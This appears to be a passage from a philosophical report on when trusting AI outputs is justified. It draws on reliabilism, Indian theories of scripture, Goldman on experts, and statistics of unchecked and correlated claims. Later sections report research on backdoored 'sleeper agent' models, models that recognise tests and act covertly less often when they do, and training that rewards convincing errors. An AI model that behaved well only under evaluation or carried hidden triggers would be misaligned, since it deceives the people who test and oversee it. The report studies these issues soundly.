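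Humphreys attributed the opacity of computations to their speed, and wrote that a human could in principle examine each step if the computation were slowed down enough. Deep learning models, which adjust millions or billions of numbers until their outputs fit a set of examples, are also opaque in another way. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, notes that anyone with the model can read all of these numbers. But in general nobody can interpret them in terms of the subject and see how they combine into a judgement about, say, a tumour. Someone with enough time to follow every multiplication might still be unable to explain why the model classified a shadow as malignant.

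### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek accept that simulations are essentially opaque but deny that this rules out knowledge. Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts Goldman's reliabilism. It holds that a researcher is justified in believing a result, even if she does not follow the steps that produced it, as long as it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

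Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman on one point, his claim that a belief can be justified even if nobody has any reason to think the process that produced it is reliable. They think this leaves out much of what scientists do, such as spending months testing their code. They therefore let the researcher rely on the simulation without surveying it, but ask her to give reasons when she claims that some way of testing it is reliable. On this view, Norman without his diary would not be a good model for a scientist, because he would have no reason to think his process reliable.

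They list four sources of reliability:

- Verification asks whether the program correctly solves the mathematical model, and validation asks whether the results match measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis asks whether models built on different assumptions give the same result. Their example compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one tracking individuals and the other tracking populations.
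- A history of successes and failures shows which methods have worked in the past.
- Expert knowledge guides the people who build and run the simulation. Durán and Formanek call it rather weak by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and regroups the indicators into three types: technical performance, the use of accepted scientific concepts and expertise, and the wider community's testing and debate. He now considers an algorithm reliable if it has a propensity to give true outputs, not merely a good track record, and he treats the indicators as evidence of that propensity.

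His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches for new uses for existing drugs. Early in 2020, Peter Richardson and colleagues used it to look for Covid-19 treatments, and it picked out baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. They could not yet check whether the drug worked in patients, so they had to ask whether they should believe the system.

Durán cites the system's search method as evidence of technical performance, since best-first search has a good record of finding promising paths through large networks of data. The evidence from scientific practice is that the network linked diseases, genes and approved drugs in ways that biologists already accepted, and that doctors and chemists had contributed to it. Baricitinib stood out because it appeared both to interfere with the virus's entry into cells and to dampen the signals that drive inflammation, while rival drugs did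 only part of this.

Scientists then tested the suggestion. Ennio Favalli and colleagues warned that baricitinib might weaken the body's antiviral defences and allow other infections, such as shingles, especially in patients with poor immunity. Richardson's group largely accepted the warning, and laboratory work continued. In the British RECOVERY trial, reported in 2022, about 12% of hospital patients given baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those given usual care. The suggestion was right, but one success is little evidence of how often the system is right.

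BenevolentAI is a convenient example for the theory because it was not very opaque. Richardson could see from the network why the drug came up. Durán also imagines a version, BenevolentAI*, that finds patterns in data without any accepted biology built in. He thinks researchers should believe its suggestions only once they fit what is known about the disease and clinical trials have shown that they work. That is sensible, but it means that most of the justification comes from checking the claim itself when the system is most opaque.

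Durán's counterexample is a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. Its score of 0.954 on a standard measure means that, given one photograph from each group, it would rank the two correctly about 95% of the time. Durán denies that anyone could be justified in believing its classifications, because the program uses nothing from criminology, psychology or law about what makes someone a criminal.

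A reliabilist might wonder why that matters if the program is right so often. A simpler objection is that the program may have learned to detect smiles. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West noticed that the criminals' pictures were official identity photographs, while the others came from the internet, where people tend to choose flattering ones. If the program did learn to detect smiles, its score would hold for photographs gathered in the same way and for few others, which is the generality problem again. Expert knowledge belongs on Durán's list partly because a photographer or a criminologist might have spotted this problem.

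### Objections from the clinic

The indicators of reliability also need checking, because a validation study depends on the quality of its measurements and an expert's approval depends on the quality of the expert's judgment. Durán and Formanek accept that they need a chain of reliable processes and state that they cannot say where it ends. They can fairly reply that the same regress affects a radiologist whose track record depends on a pathologist's, and that people still rely on radiologists.

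But Durán also offers no way to weigh the indicators when they conflict, which causes problems in clinical practice. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers a doctor who disagrees with an AI system. Under computational reliabilism, she should defer to whichever is more reliable, but often nobody knows which that is. If the doctor is right 80% of the time and the evidence is consistent with the system being right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time, a list of favourable indicators will not show which is more reliable. A direct comparison on the same kind of patient might, but the result may no longer hold after the developer updates the system.

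A good record also doesn't show when a system will fail. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) recall that a neural network was the most accurate. But another model, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the data because the hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, some of them would have died. The team rejected the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and nobody could see what else it had learned.

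More testing on the same hospitals' records would not have revealed the problem, because the predictions were right and would have become wrong only when doctors acted on them. Inspecting a model, even a simpler one trained on the same data, can reveal such a danger before anyone is hurt.

Humphreys raised a related worry about very serious errors that are too rare to change a system's record much. Suppose that a face recognition program with an excellent history wrongly places an innocent man at a murder scene. The error barely changes the program's rate of correct identifications, but Humphreys thinks that such an error can be reason enough to stop calling the program reliable.

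Durán replies that serious errors of this kind occur when some indicator of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. The Ariane 5 rocket went out of control about 37 seconds into its first flight because its guidance software tried to store a number too large for the space available. The software had worked on Ariane 4, which had a different flight path, but nobody had properly verified it for Ariane 5. On Durán's account, people should have suspended their confidence in the software as soon as they moved it to a new rocket.

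This is good advice, but a missing indicator is easier to identify after a crash than before one. Humphreys also seems to confuse how bad an error is with how much it reveals about the system. Calling a husky a wolf because there is snow in the picture is a harmless mistake, but anyone who learns the cause should expect many more mistakes on pictures with snow. A fatal error caused by a freak electrical fault may reveal almost nothing about the next thousand cases. The husky error should therefore lower confidence in the system's reliability, while the fatal error is a reason to demand a higher standard before using the system at all.

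People affected by a decision may also deserve reasons. Suppose a hospital refuses a woman a transplant on the advice of a system that is right 95% of the time. If the hospital tells her that the system counted her as a smoker, she can show that she has never smoked. She would not know to correct this if the hospital told her only how often the system is right.

Defenders of opaque systems reply that doctors already manage without many explanations. Alex John London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it was effective. This is a better reply to those who demand a mechanism than to the patient, who wants to know which facts about her the hospital used. Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) accept part of her complaint. They argue that a system's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its output, but that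 the doctor must deliberate further to be justified in acting on it.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, try to make reliability more useful to patients and others outside the consultation. They treat the doctor and the AI system as a team, and take a record of fewer errors than either makes alone as evidence that the team is reliable. They warn that such a result can hide higher error rates in some groups, as the 95% in the pharmacists' table hides the 40%. They therefore want teams to report more than accuracy, including whether the result still holds after updates. This would help a patient decide whether to accept the team's verdict, but she would still need to know the reasons for it in her own case to contest it.

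### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning models, but argues that none of the familiar justifications explains why. The most obvious one is past success, which developers measure by testing a model on examples that were not used in training. A high score doesn't establish how the model will behave in use, because training can produce many models that score equally well on the test and then behave differently. Duede adds that unusual cases are common in many fields, so even a large test will miss many kinds of them.

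His point about unusual cases needs a qualification. If the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will be used on, the score is a fair estimate of how often the model will be right, even if many cases are unusual. The score does not show which cases the model will get wrong, how much harm those errors will do, or what will happen if the mix of cases changes.

Scientists have reasons to trust instruments besides their track record. A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands regularly as it warms, so a physicist can work out the temperatures at which the thermometer will stop being accurate. A computer simulation carries out a procedure that someone chose because a theory supports it. Duede calls instruments like the thermometer physically mediated and those like the simulation theoretically mediated. A deep learning model that detects tumours runs on physical hardware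 and uses well-understood mathematics, but neither explains why its particular numbers should correspond to tumours.

A scientist usually cannot follow all of an expert's reasoning. Duede thinks the scientist may still presume that the expert follows the best practices of the field and is not being dishonest, but cannot presume the same of a model, because she stands in a different relation to the process behind its output. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that scientists manage their dependence on one another through trust between people who can answer for what they do, and that an AI system cannot take responsibility. Scientists can therefore only rely on it, and if it is opaque they rely on it blindly.

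Duede concludes that trust in deep learning needs a new kind of justification, which may be too strong. The pharmacist's evidence about her system consists of test results, some knowledge of how developers built it, and other people's reports, which are all familiar kinds of evidence. But knowing how developers built the system adds unusually little, so although it has a good record, she has no theory of when that record will stop holding.

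### Whether AI output is testimony

Duede wrote mainly about models that classify and predict. Language models answer in sentences, so it is easy to treat them as speakers. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) borrows a distinction that Miranda Fricker took from Edward Craig. People treat a thermometer as a mere source and check its calibration, but they treat a person as an informant, whom they can challenge and whose retractions they accept. The paper argues that people already use AI systems as informants, and so commit themselves in practice to treating the output as testimony, whatever it fundamentally is.

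Drivers plead with cars that won't start, so the way people treat a thing doesn't settle whether it makes sense to treat it that way. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits the products of human testimony but lacks the standing of someone who testifies, because it takes no responsibility for its output. The paper predicts that a model will preserve the general pattern of what people say better than who said it, the exact wording, or later reasons for doubt. If so, a model might repeat a drug claim that appears in 50 articles but miss the one notice retracting the study they all cite.

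Philosophers who defend the assurance view of testimony would also exclude AI output. They hold that a speaker who tells someone something gives her word for it, and that this assurance partly justifies the hearer's belief. A system that cannot give its word could not provide that part of the justification. Lackey objects that an eavesdropper who hears the same words, with the same background knowledge, seems just as justified as the person addressed. If she is right, the lack of assurance does not by itself make AI output worse evidence, though a person who has given her word may take more care to be right.

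Other recent proposals give qualified answers. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, defends a category of "technological testimony", building on Ori Freiman's idea that AI output lies between a person's word and an instrument's reading. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 master's thesis, suggests reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, while remembering that this is only a model. In abstracts for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), John Greco proposes different models for different technologies, and Ted Mark treats a language model as a reporter of what some authority would say. For Mark, a user is justified if the authority is a real expert on the subject and has asserted the claim, the model reports it accurately, and the user has good reason to think so.

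An advantage of Mark's account is that the user knows what to check. The pharmacist can look for the reference book that the system is supposed to be reporting and see whether it contains the dose. The account fits less well when the system produces something that no authority has asserted, such as a new proof.

The subject of the claim also matters. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst 2026) requires a report to refer to its subject and to be partly caused by it. Šekrst argues that language models' statements about their own minds do not meet these conditions, because they vary with the wording of the question and show no dependence on an inner state. A model's answer about a drug more plausibly meets them, because the drug affected patients, doctors recorded the effects, and the model learned from those records.

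Whether AI output counts as testimony matters most to non-reductionists, who hold that a hearer may believe testimony by default. But their arguments for default trust were about people. Reid thought that nature had given humans a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe others. Nobody has shown that training gives a language model a tendency to tell the truth on every subject. Burge took an intelligible message as a sign of a rational source, and extended a similar entitlement to computers in a 1998 essay on computer proofs. Fluent language is a weaker sign of truth now that machines produce convincing proofs of false theorems. A non-reductionist can therefore count AI output as testimony and still ask for evidence before believing it.

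Such evidence is in one way easier to get about a system than about a person, because testers can ask the same system thousands of questions with known answers. But the pharmacist cannot run these tests herself, so she relies on a report from the developer or an outside laboratory and has to decide whether to believe the people who wrote it.

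## From claims that were checked to claims that cannot be

The pharmacist's system has a record only on questions whose answers somebody could look up. People often want to rely on such a record for questions whose answers nobody can look up. For example, an editor who reads French but not Hungarian might hire one translator for a French novel and a Hungarian one. She compares his French translation with the original and finds it excellent, so she trusts his Hungarian translation and publishes it unchecked. Philosophers in India were arguing about this kind of inference more than fifteen hundred years ago.

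### Medicine as evidence for the Veda

The Nyāya school of Indian philosophy treated the word of a trustworthy speaker as a source of knowledge distinct from perception and inference. Its founding text, the *Nyāya-sūtra*, dates from around the second century. Its members also believed what the Veda, their sacred texts, taught about things nobody can observe, such as whether a sacrifice leads to heaven. They therefore had to show that whoever composed the Veda was trustworthy.

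Freschi (2012), in *Nyāya approach to the validity of Sacred Texts*, explains that early members of the school argued from medicine to the Veda. They held that the Veda's authors had also composed the Āyurveda, the traditional science of medicine, which people can check by other means. *The Sarva-Darsana-Samgraha*, a survey of Indian philosophical systems, quotes the original aphorism, which likens the Veda to "spells and the medical science". The spells were supposed to counteract poison, so people could see whether they worked. Vātsyāyana, an early commentator, added that people can also see the results of following parts of the Veda itself, such as its advice that a man who wants a village should perform a sacrifice.

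Vātsyāyana thought that trustworthy authors know the truth directly, have compassion for living beings and want to pass on what they know. The first quality is competence, and the other two cover much of what this report calls honesty. A remedy that works is evidence of all three, because an ignorant author would probably have got the remedy wrong and a malicious one might have recommended something harmful.

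The evidence from spells is weaker than it looks. Many snakebites inject little or no venom, so a victim may recover after hearing a useless spell. To learn whether a spell works, an observer would have to compare people who heard it with people who didn't.

Jayanta, a later Nyāya philosopher, rejected the argument from medicine for another reason. According to *पौरुषेयत्वे नैयायिकाः*, an essay on the school's view of the Veda's authorship, he argued that the Āyurveda was well known to be the work of human authors such as Caraka, whereas God had composed the Veda. If so, the success of medicine is not evidence that the Veda's author is reliable.

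Even if the authors were the same, someone who is reliable about medicine may be unreliable about heaven. Nyāya philosophers tended to reply by equating reliability with omniscience, so that anyone who could know about medicine could also know about everything else. Reliability about medicine would then imply reliability about heaven, but a cured fever would no longer be enough evidence of reliability, because the cure is about as likely if the author knew only medicine as if he knew everything.

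The rival Mīmāṃsā school held that the Veda is eternal and has no author, and is therefore free from human influence. The Buddhists answered that nobody could understand such a text, because no speaker would have meant one thing by a word rather than another. Removing the author rules out a lying author, but it also removes anyone whose knowledge could explain why the text is true.

### Dharmakīrti's limits on scripture

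Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of the sixth or seventh century, allowed much less. According to *Scripture, Logic, Language* (Tillemans 1999), Dharmakīrti divided things into three kinds: those people can perceive, such as a vase; those they can infer from facts, such as the impermanence of things; and those that are "radically inaccessible", including the heavens and the details of karma, the law by which actions in one life have results in another.

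Dharmakīrti thought that people should not use scripture to settle any question about the first two kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011), he held that perception and reasoning override even the scriptures of one's own school. He allowed people to rely on scripture only for radically inaccessible matters, because there is no other way to find out about them.

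A scripture has to pass three tests before anyone relies on it in this way. Perception must not refute its teachings about perceptible things, reasoning must not refute its teachings about things that people can work out, and its teachings about inaccessible things must be consistent with one another.

Tillemans points out that the argument behind these tests is inductive. People find that a scripture is right about things they can investigate, and infer that it is also right about things they cannot. The scripture must therefore contain claims that could have turned out false. A book that consistently describes only heaven would pass the tests if they were taken literally, because perception and ordinary reasoning could not refute it, but it would not support this inference. In another version of the argument, Dharmakīrti starts from the four noble truths, the central Buddhist teaching about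 suffering and how to end it. He believed that reason could establish these truths, and that scriptures which were right about the most important matters should be right about the rest.

He thought that a scripture that passes the tests is still fallible, and wrote that an inference from it "has no claim to certainty". Śākyabuddhi, an eighth-century commentator, explained that people who want to set out on the spiritual path need scripture, although objective facts do not support the inference. Later Tibetan textbooks, however, treated such inferences much like other valid reasons.

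An earlier Buddhist, Āryadeva, also used the argument in reverse. He held that because members of rival schools were wrong about matters open to reasoning, they must be wrong about inaccessible ones too. In a sixth-century commentary on this passage, Dharmapāla added that inaccessible matters are harder to understand. If he is right, the reverse argument is the stronger of the two. A translator who makes mistakes in easy French will probably make them in difficult French, but one who translates easy French well may still fail at difficult French.

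### Goldman's eclipse

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layman can choose between two experts who disagree on a subject he doesn't understand. He calls a statement esoteric if a layman cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if he can. The same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000, a layman could only guess whether this was true, but people in Santa Fe will be able to find out on the day by looking up.

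If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, a layman can conclude that she has some special way of knowing, even if he never learns what it is. Goldman adds that many such successes are hard to explain by luck. A doctor may have tens of thousands of medicines to choose from, so she is unlikely to guess one that works. If the astronomer trains students, her record gives the layman some reason to trust them too.

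The eclipse is a better test than the French novel in one respect. The layman could not check the prediction when the astronomer made it, so at that point it was the kind of claim he wants to know about. But the astronomer knew that everyone would eventually be able to check it, whereas some claims always remain esoteric.

Success in predicting eclipses may also be weak evidence that an expert's other beliefs are true. In the seventh century BC, scholars at the Assyrian court could often predict when a lunar eclipse was possible. They also believed that some eclipses foretold the king's death, and kings sometimes put a substitute on the throne until the danger passed. A courtier who had watched the predictions come true would have been right to trust the scholars about the next eclipse, but not about what it meant for the king.

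Goldman describes four other kinds of evidence that a layman can use:

- The experts' arguments may help even if he cannot judge them directly. If one expert always has an answer to her rival's evidence and he never has an answer to hers, she probably knows more, though a polished debater can give a false impression.
- Other experts may agree with one side, which means more if they did not simply copy their opinion.
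- Credentials and third-party assessments show what other experts think of each one's competence.
- One expert may have an interest or bias that the other lacks.

He thinks track records may be the best evidence, but admits that laymen can seldom get them. A juror, for example, cannot leave the trial to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

### What 300 clean checks show

Suppose the editor picks 300 sentences at random from the French translation and finds no mistakes. If a share p of all the sentences contain a mistake, the chance of picking 300 good ones is (1 − p)^300. She can ask how large p could be before a clean sample became surprising. Setting the chance at 5% gives:

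(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

The solution is just under 1%. If more than 1% of the sentences were bad, fewer than one such sample in 20 would contain no bad sentences, so she can take 1% as a 95% upper bound on the error rate.

For a large number n of clean checks, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Thirty clean checks give a bound of about 10%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%. A single mistake among the 300 sentences would have raised the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. If one mistake in 10,000 sentences would be too many, the editor needs about 30,000 clean checks, more than the number of sentences in most novels.

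The bound covers only the sentences from which she drew the sample. If she read the first 300 sentences instead, the result would not cover the end of the book, which the translator may have rushed. The bound also doesn't cover the Hungarian translation. At most about 1% of the French sentences are bad, but the sample is compatible with any share of the Hungarian ones being bad. If both novels have the same number of sentences, the upper bound for the two together is therefore about 50.5%. Reading every sentence of the French translation would not bring it below 50%.

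To draw any conclusion about the Hungarian translation, she has to assume something about how its error rate relates to that of the French one. If she assumes that the translator's error rate in Hungarian is at most five times his rate in French, the bound for Hungarian is about 5%. But she cannot use the French sentences to check that assumption. It could be wrong because Hungarian is harder for him, because he has some reason to mistranslate that book, or because he took more care over the book he expected her to check.

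### When the uncheckable claims are harder

The translator may know Hungarian less well. If he is honest and aware of this, he will tell the editor before he accepts the job. But his honesty doesn't protect her from mistakes he doesn't notice, and a translator who misunderstands an idiom usually doesn't notice.

Claims are often hard to check for the same reasons they are hard to get right, such as a lack of evidence or a long chain of reasoning. An expert's claims about the distant future, for example, are harder to check than her claims about next week, and she is also more likely to get them wrong. But a woman who says she had toast for breakfast is very likely right, even if nobody else can confirm it.

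If a hearer can sort the checkable claims by difficulty, he can see how the error rate changes as they get harder. Suppose an expert gets 1% of the easiest questions wrong, then 2%, 4% and 8% at the next three levels. If the uncheckable questions are one level harder still and the trend continues, she will get about 16% of them wrong, well above her average of about 4% on the checkable ones. The trend may not continue, so 16% is a rough guess, but it is a better guess than her average.

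AI researchers study a related problem, because people may soon have to train systems on questions that are too hard for people to answer. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI imitated this situation by using a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, in place of human supervisors. The weak model labeled questions, and the researchers trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, some of which were wrong. The researchers had the correct answers all along, so they could measure how well GPT-4 did.

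"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" compared GPT-4 trained on a weaker model's labels with GPT-4 trained on correct labels. If the weak model scored 60% and GPT-4 trained on correct labels scored 90%, a score of 75% would close half the gap. On language tasks, ordinary training on the weak labels closed about half the gap, and a method that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answer when it was confident closed nearly 80%. But for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, ordinary training closed only about a tenth.

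GPT-4 evidently learned to do more than copy its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warned that real cases may be harder. GPT-4's training data already included much human writing about similar questions, and future systems may have no such help with questions that no human can answer. A strong model may also imitate human mistakes more easily than it imitates a small model's.

Later results are mixed. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on easy questions often did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard questions. In November 2025, Yeganeh Kordi and colleagues published a more detailed study of six sets of questions, ranked by how well thousands of language models had answered them rather than by how hard they looked to people. They found that training at one level of difficulty often carried over poorly to distant levels, and that neither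 easy nor hard training questions gave consistent improvements across the whole range.

Even a good result in these experiments would not let a user infer a model's reliability on hard questions from its record on easy ones. Suppose training on easy questions raises a model's score on hard ones from 30% to 50%, and training on hard questions would have done no better. The training has carried over perfectly, but the model still gets half the hard questions wrong. If it gets 99% of the easy ones right, a user who judges it by those will trust its answers to hard questions far too much.

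### When the source has another motive

The translator may know Hungarian perfectly but quietly improve the dull passages because he has written a flattering biography of the Hungarian author. Readers can't tell this from his good translation of a French book, because he had no reason to change that one.

People who want to deceive often choose claims that nobody can check, and may first build a good record on claims that can be checked. A swindler might borrow £100 from a neighbour ten times and repay it promptly each time, then ask for £20,000 and disappear. Repaying the small loans cost him little and earned the neighbour's trust. The repayments were good evidence that he would repay another £100, but they didn't show what he would do when he could gain more by keeping the money.

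Honesty prevents this kind of fraud, but an honest source may still be biased. Goldman notes that an interest can make an expert's opinion less accurate even when she states it sincerely. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the difference may be innocent, since companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs that already look promising. But such a gap can appear without anyone lying, and a whole field can share a bias. Its members will then sincerely confirm one another's mistakes.

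It is unclear whether AI systems have motives, but training can have a similar effect. Training rewards correct answers when a program can check them, but when people judge the answers, it can also reward convincing mistakes, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. A model's excellent record in arithmetic may therefore be a poor guide to the reliability of its advice on a subject where nobody can check its answers.

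A developer's other aims can also affect a model's work on tasks that seem unrelated to them. In November 2025, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that 19% of the programs written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had serious security flaws when the request mentioned nothing politically sensitive, compared with 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line, and did not claim that anyone had intended it. Whatever the cause, a buyer who tested the model only on ordinary requests would have underestimated the risk to a customer in Tibet.

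### When the source expects a check

Suppose the translator knows that the editor reads French but not Hungarian. He polishes the French translation for months, then runs the Hungarian novel through a cheap translation program and hands in the result as his own work. An honest translator wouldn't do that, but even honest people tend to work more carefully when they expect someone to look at the result. A radiologist who knows that her hospital is auditing this week's scans may look at each one twice without meaning to deceive anybody, and her error rate for the week will be lower than usual.

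A source that recognises most checks can pass many of them despite a serious fault. For example, a system might misbehave in 10% of cases when nothing suggests a test, and never when it recognises one. If it recognises 99% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.1% of them and have about a 74% chance of passing 300 tests without a fault. If it passes them all, the rule of three would put its error rate at 1% or less, although the rate in real use would be 10%.

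In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed that a model can behave in roughly this way. They trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Someone could have run a million tests using only 2023 prompts without discovering the flaws. The standard safety training that the researchers tried did not reliably remove the behaviour. They had trained the models to behave this way deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often the behaviour arises by itself.

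Models often recognise tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models a mixture of test material and records of real use, and asked which was which. Given one example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that a model's awareness of being tested can grow during training. In an experimental OpenAI training run, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Awareness may have been more common than these figures show, since a model may detect signs of a test without writing about them.

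The same report found that awareness of a test affected the models' behavior, with fewer covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information, when their reasoning treated the situation as a test. The researchers also trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, which reduced its rate of covert actions in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the model mention tests more often, so part of the improvement may not extend to real use.

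By 2026, models' ability to recognise tests had become an obstacle to testing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its February report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, said that Apollo had tried an early version and seen no extreme misbehaviour. But Apollo gave no formal assessment, because the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its behaviour in real use without a lot of further work. This was reasonable, because a model that behaves well only when tested is about as likely to behave well in a test it recognises as a model that always behaves well.

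Surprise checks can help, and testers can sample real work after a system has finished it, when it is too late to behave differently. But this works only if the source cannot tell which claims are checkable. The translator knows that the editor will pick no Hungarian sentences, so he can take less care with them even if he doesn't know which French ones she will pick. If she has a friend who reads Hungarian and doesn't mention it to him, she can send the friend 300 random sentences from the second novel. This would test the right book, and the translator would have had no reason to prepare for it. Some claims, such as Dharmakīrti's details of karma, cannot be tested this way because nobody is able to check them.

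## Agreement, audits and rewards where no full check exists

A family wants to know whether their grandfather attended a village wedding in 1951. No photographs or guest list survive, so nobody can check any more. The five guests who are still alive all say he was there. Five people saying so seems much better evidence than one, but how much better depends on whether they all remember it themselves.

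### Five witnesses or one

Suppose each guest gets such a question wrong 10% of the time, whichever answer is correct. A guest then says the grandfather was there with probability 0.9 if he was and 0.1 if he wasn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 9. If the guests make their mistakes independently, the ratios multiply, so when all five say he was there, the combined ratio is 9^5, or 59,049. Even if the family started with only one chance in a thousand that he was there, they should now be about 98% sure.

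Now suppose there is a 20% chance that four of the guests are only repeating what the fifth once told them. In that case, the five answers are worth no more than one. The chance that all five say yes is then:

- if he was there: 0.8 × 0.9^5 + 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.652
- if he wasn't: 0.8 × 0.1^5 + 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.020

Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of about 33, which would raise a one-in-a-thousand chance to only about 3%. Five independent guests would almost never all make the same mistake, so nearly all the risk of a shared mistake comes from copying. Even a 1% chance of copying would cut the ratio from 59,049 to about 590. To keep the ratio at half of 59,049 or more, the family would have to put the chance of copying at about one in 10,000 or less.

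Asking more guests does not solve the problem. With the same 20% chance that everyone copied, the ratio is about 37 for three guests, 33 for five and only 14 for twenty. With more guests, it keeps falling towards 9, the ratio for a single guest. Twenty independent guests who are each right 90% of the time would all be right only 12% of the time, so if all twenty agree, the family should suspect that they share a source.

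In this model, four guests saying yes and one saying no is therefore much better evidence than five matching answers, because the disagreement shows that they didn't all copy the same person. The ratio is 9^4 divided by 9, or 729. Real people also misremember what they copy, so in practice a single dissenter is weaker evidence that they didn't all copy the same person.

### How hadith critics graded their sources

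Muslim scholars faced the family's problem on a much larger scale. A hadith is a report of something Muhammad said or did. By the ninth century, scholars were sorting through enormous numbers of hadiths about events some two hundred years earlier. Each report came with an *isnad*, a list of the people who had passed it on. Nobody could check what Muhammad had said or done, so scholars investigated the people on the list. Ali ibn al-Madini, an early authority, said that knowing the narrators was half of knowledge.

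The critics graded each narrator on uprightness and accuracy, which correspond roughly to honesty and competence. An upright narrator was a Muslim of good conduct who did not lie. An accurate one preserved reports faithfully, in memory or in writing. A pious man with a bad memory failed on accuracy. To judge accuracy, critics compared a narrator's reports with those of the same teacher's other pupils, and marked him down if his versions often differed from theirs. They also collected dates and places, which could expose a narrator who claimed to have heard something from someone who had died before the narrator was born.

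In the standard scheme, a sound report needed an unbroken chain of upright and accurate narrators. It also had to be free of hidden defects and conflicts with better-attested reports. If the narrators were upright but somewhat less accurate, the report received the lower grade of "good".

Reports carried by many separate chains had a special status called *tawatur*. At every stage, so many people had passed on such a report that they could not conceivably have invented it together. Scholars disagreed about how many people this took. Some suggested numbers from four to seventy, while others refused to name one. The calculation about the wedding guests supports those who refused, because the chance of a common source matters far more than the number of people. Scholars also required the first narrators to have seen or heard what they reported, so a shared opinion did not qualify, however many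 people held it.

A report has *tawatur* only if many people passed it on at every stage. In a famous hadith, Muhammad says that actions are judged by intentions. By some counts, more than two hundred people passed it on from Yahya ibn Said, an eighth-century scholar in Medina. But Yahya had heard it from one man, who had heard it from another, who reported hearing it from the caliph Umar. Muslim scholars accepted the report as sound because they trusted these men, but many denied that it had *tawatur*. The agreement among Yahya's many pupils is excellent evidence of what he taught, but it doesn't show whether he had heard the hadith correctly.

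Modern historians call someone in Yahya's position a common link. They think people often forged chains, so they also compare the wording of different versions. Some disagreement is again a good sign, because if each pupil's line has its own small variations, the later narrators probably did not all copy one text and invent separate chains for it. The comparison can show that a report goes back to the common link, but seldom that it is older.

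### Language models that share mistakes

A person who asks three AI models the same question and gets the same answer is in a similar position to the family. The models may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among these at random would match a third of the time. Pairs of models actually matched 60% of the time on average. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

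Models from the same company tended to share more mistakes, as did models with the same basic design. But more accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. This makes it harder to get independent opinions by asking the best model from each company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a different measure. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so they subtract the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

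similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time if they were independent. If they agree 88% of the time, their similarity is about 0.36, where 0 means no more agreement than expected from independent models and 1 means perfect agreement. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

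These similarities matter when one model grades another, because a judge that shares a mistake with the model it is grading will mark the mistake as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time. Yet the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

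Statisticians often express the loss of independence as an effective number of sources. For n sources whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

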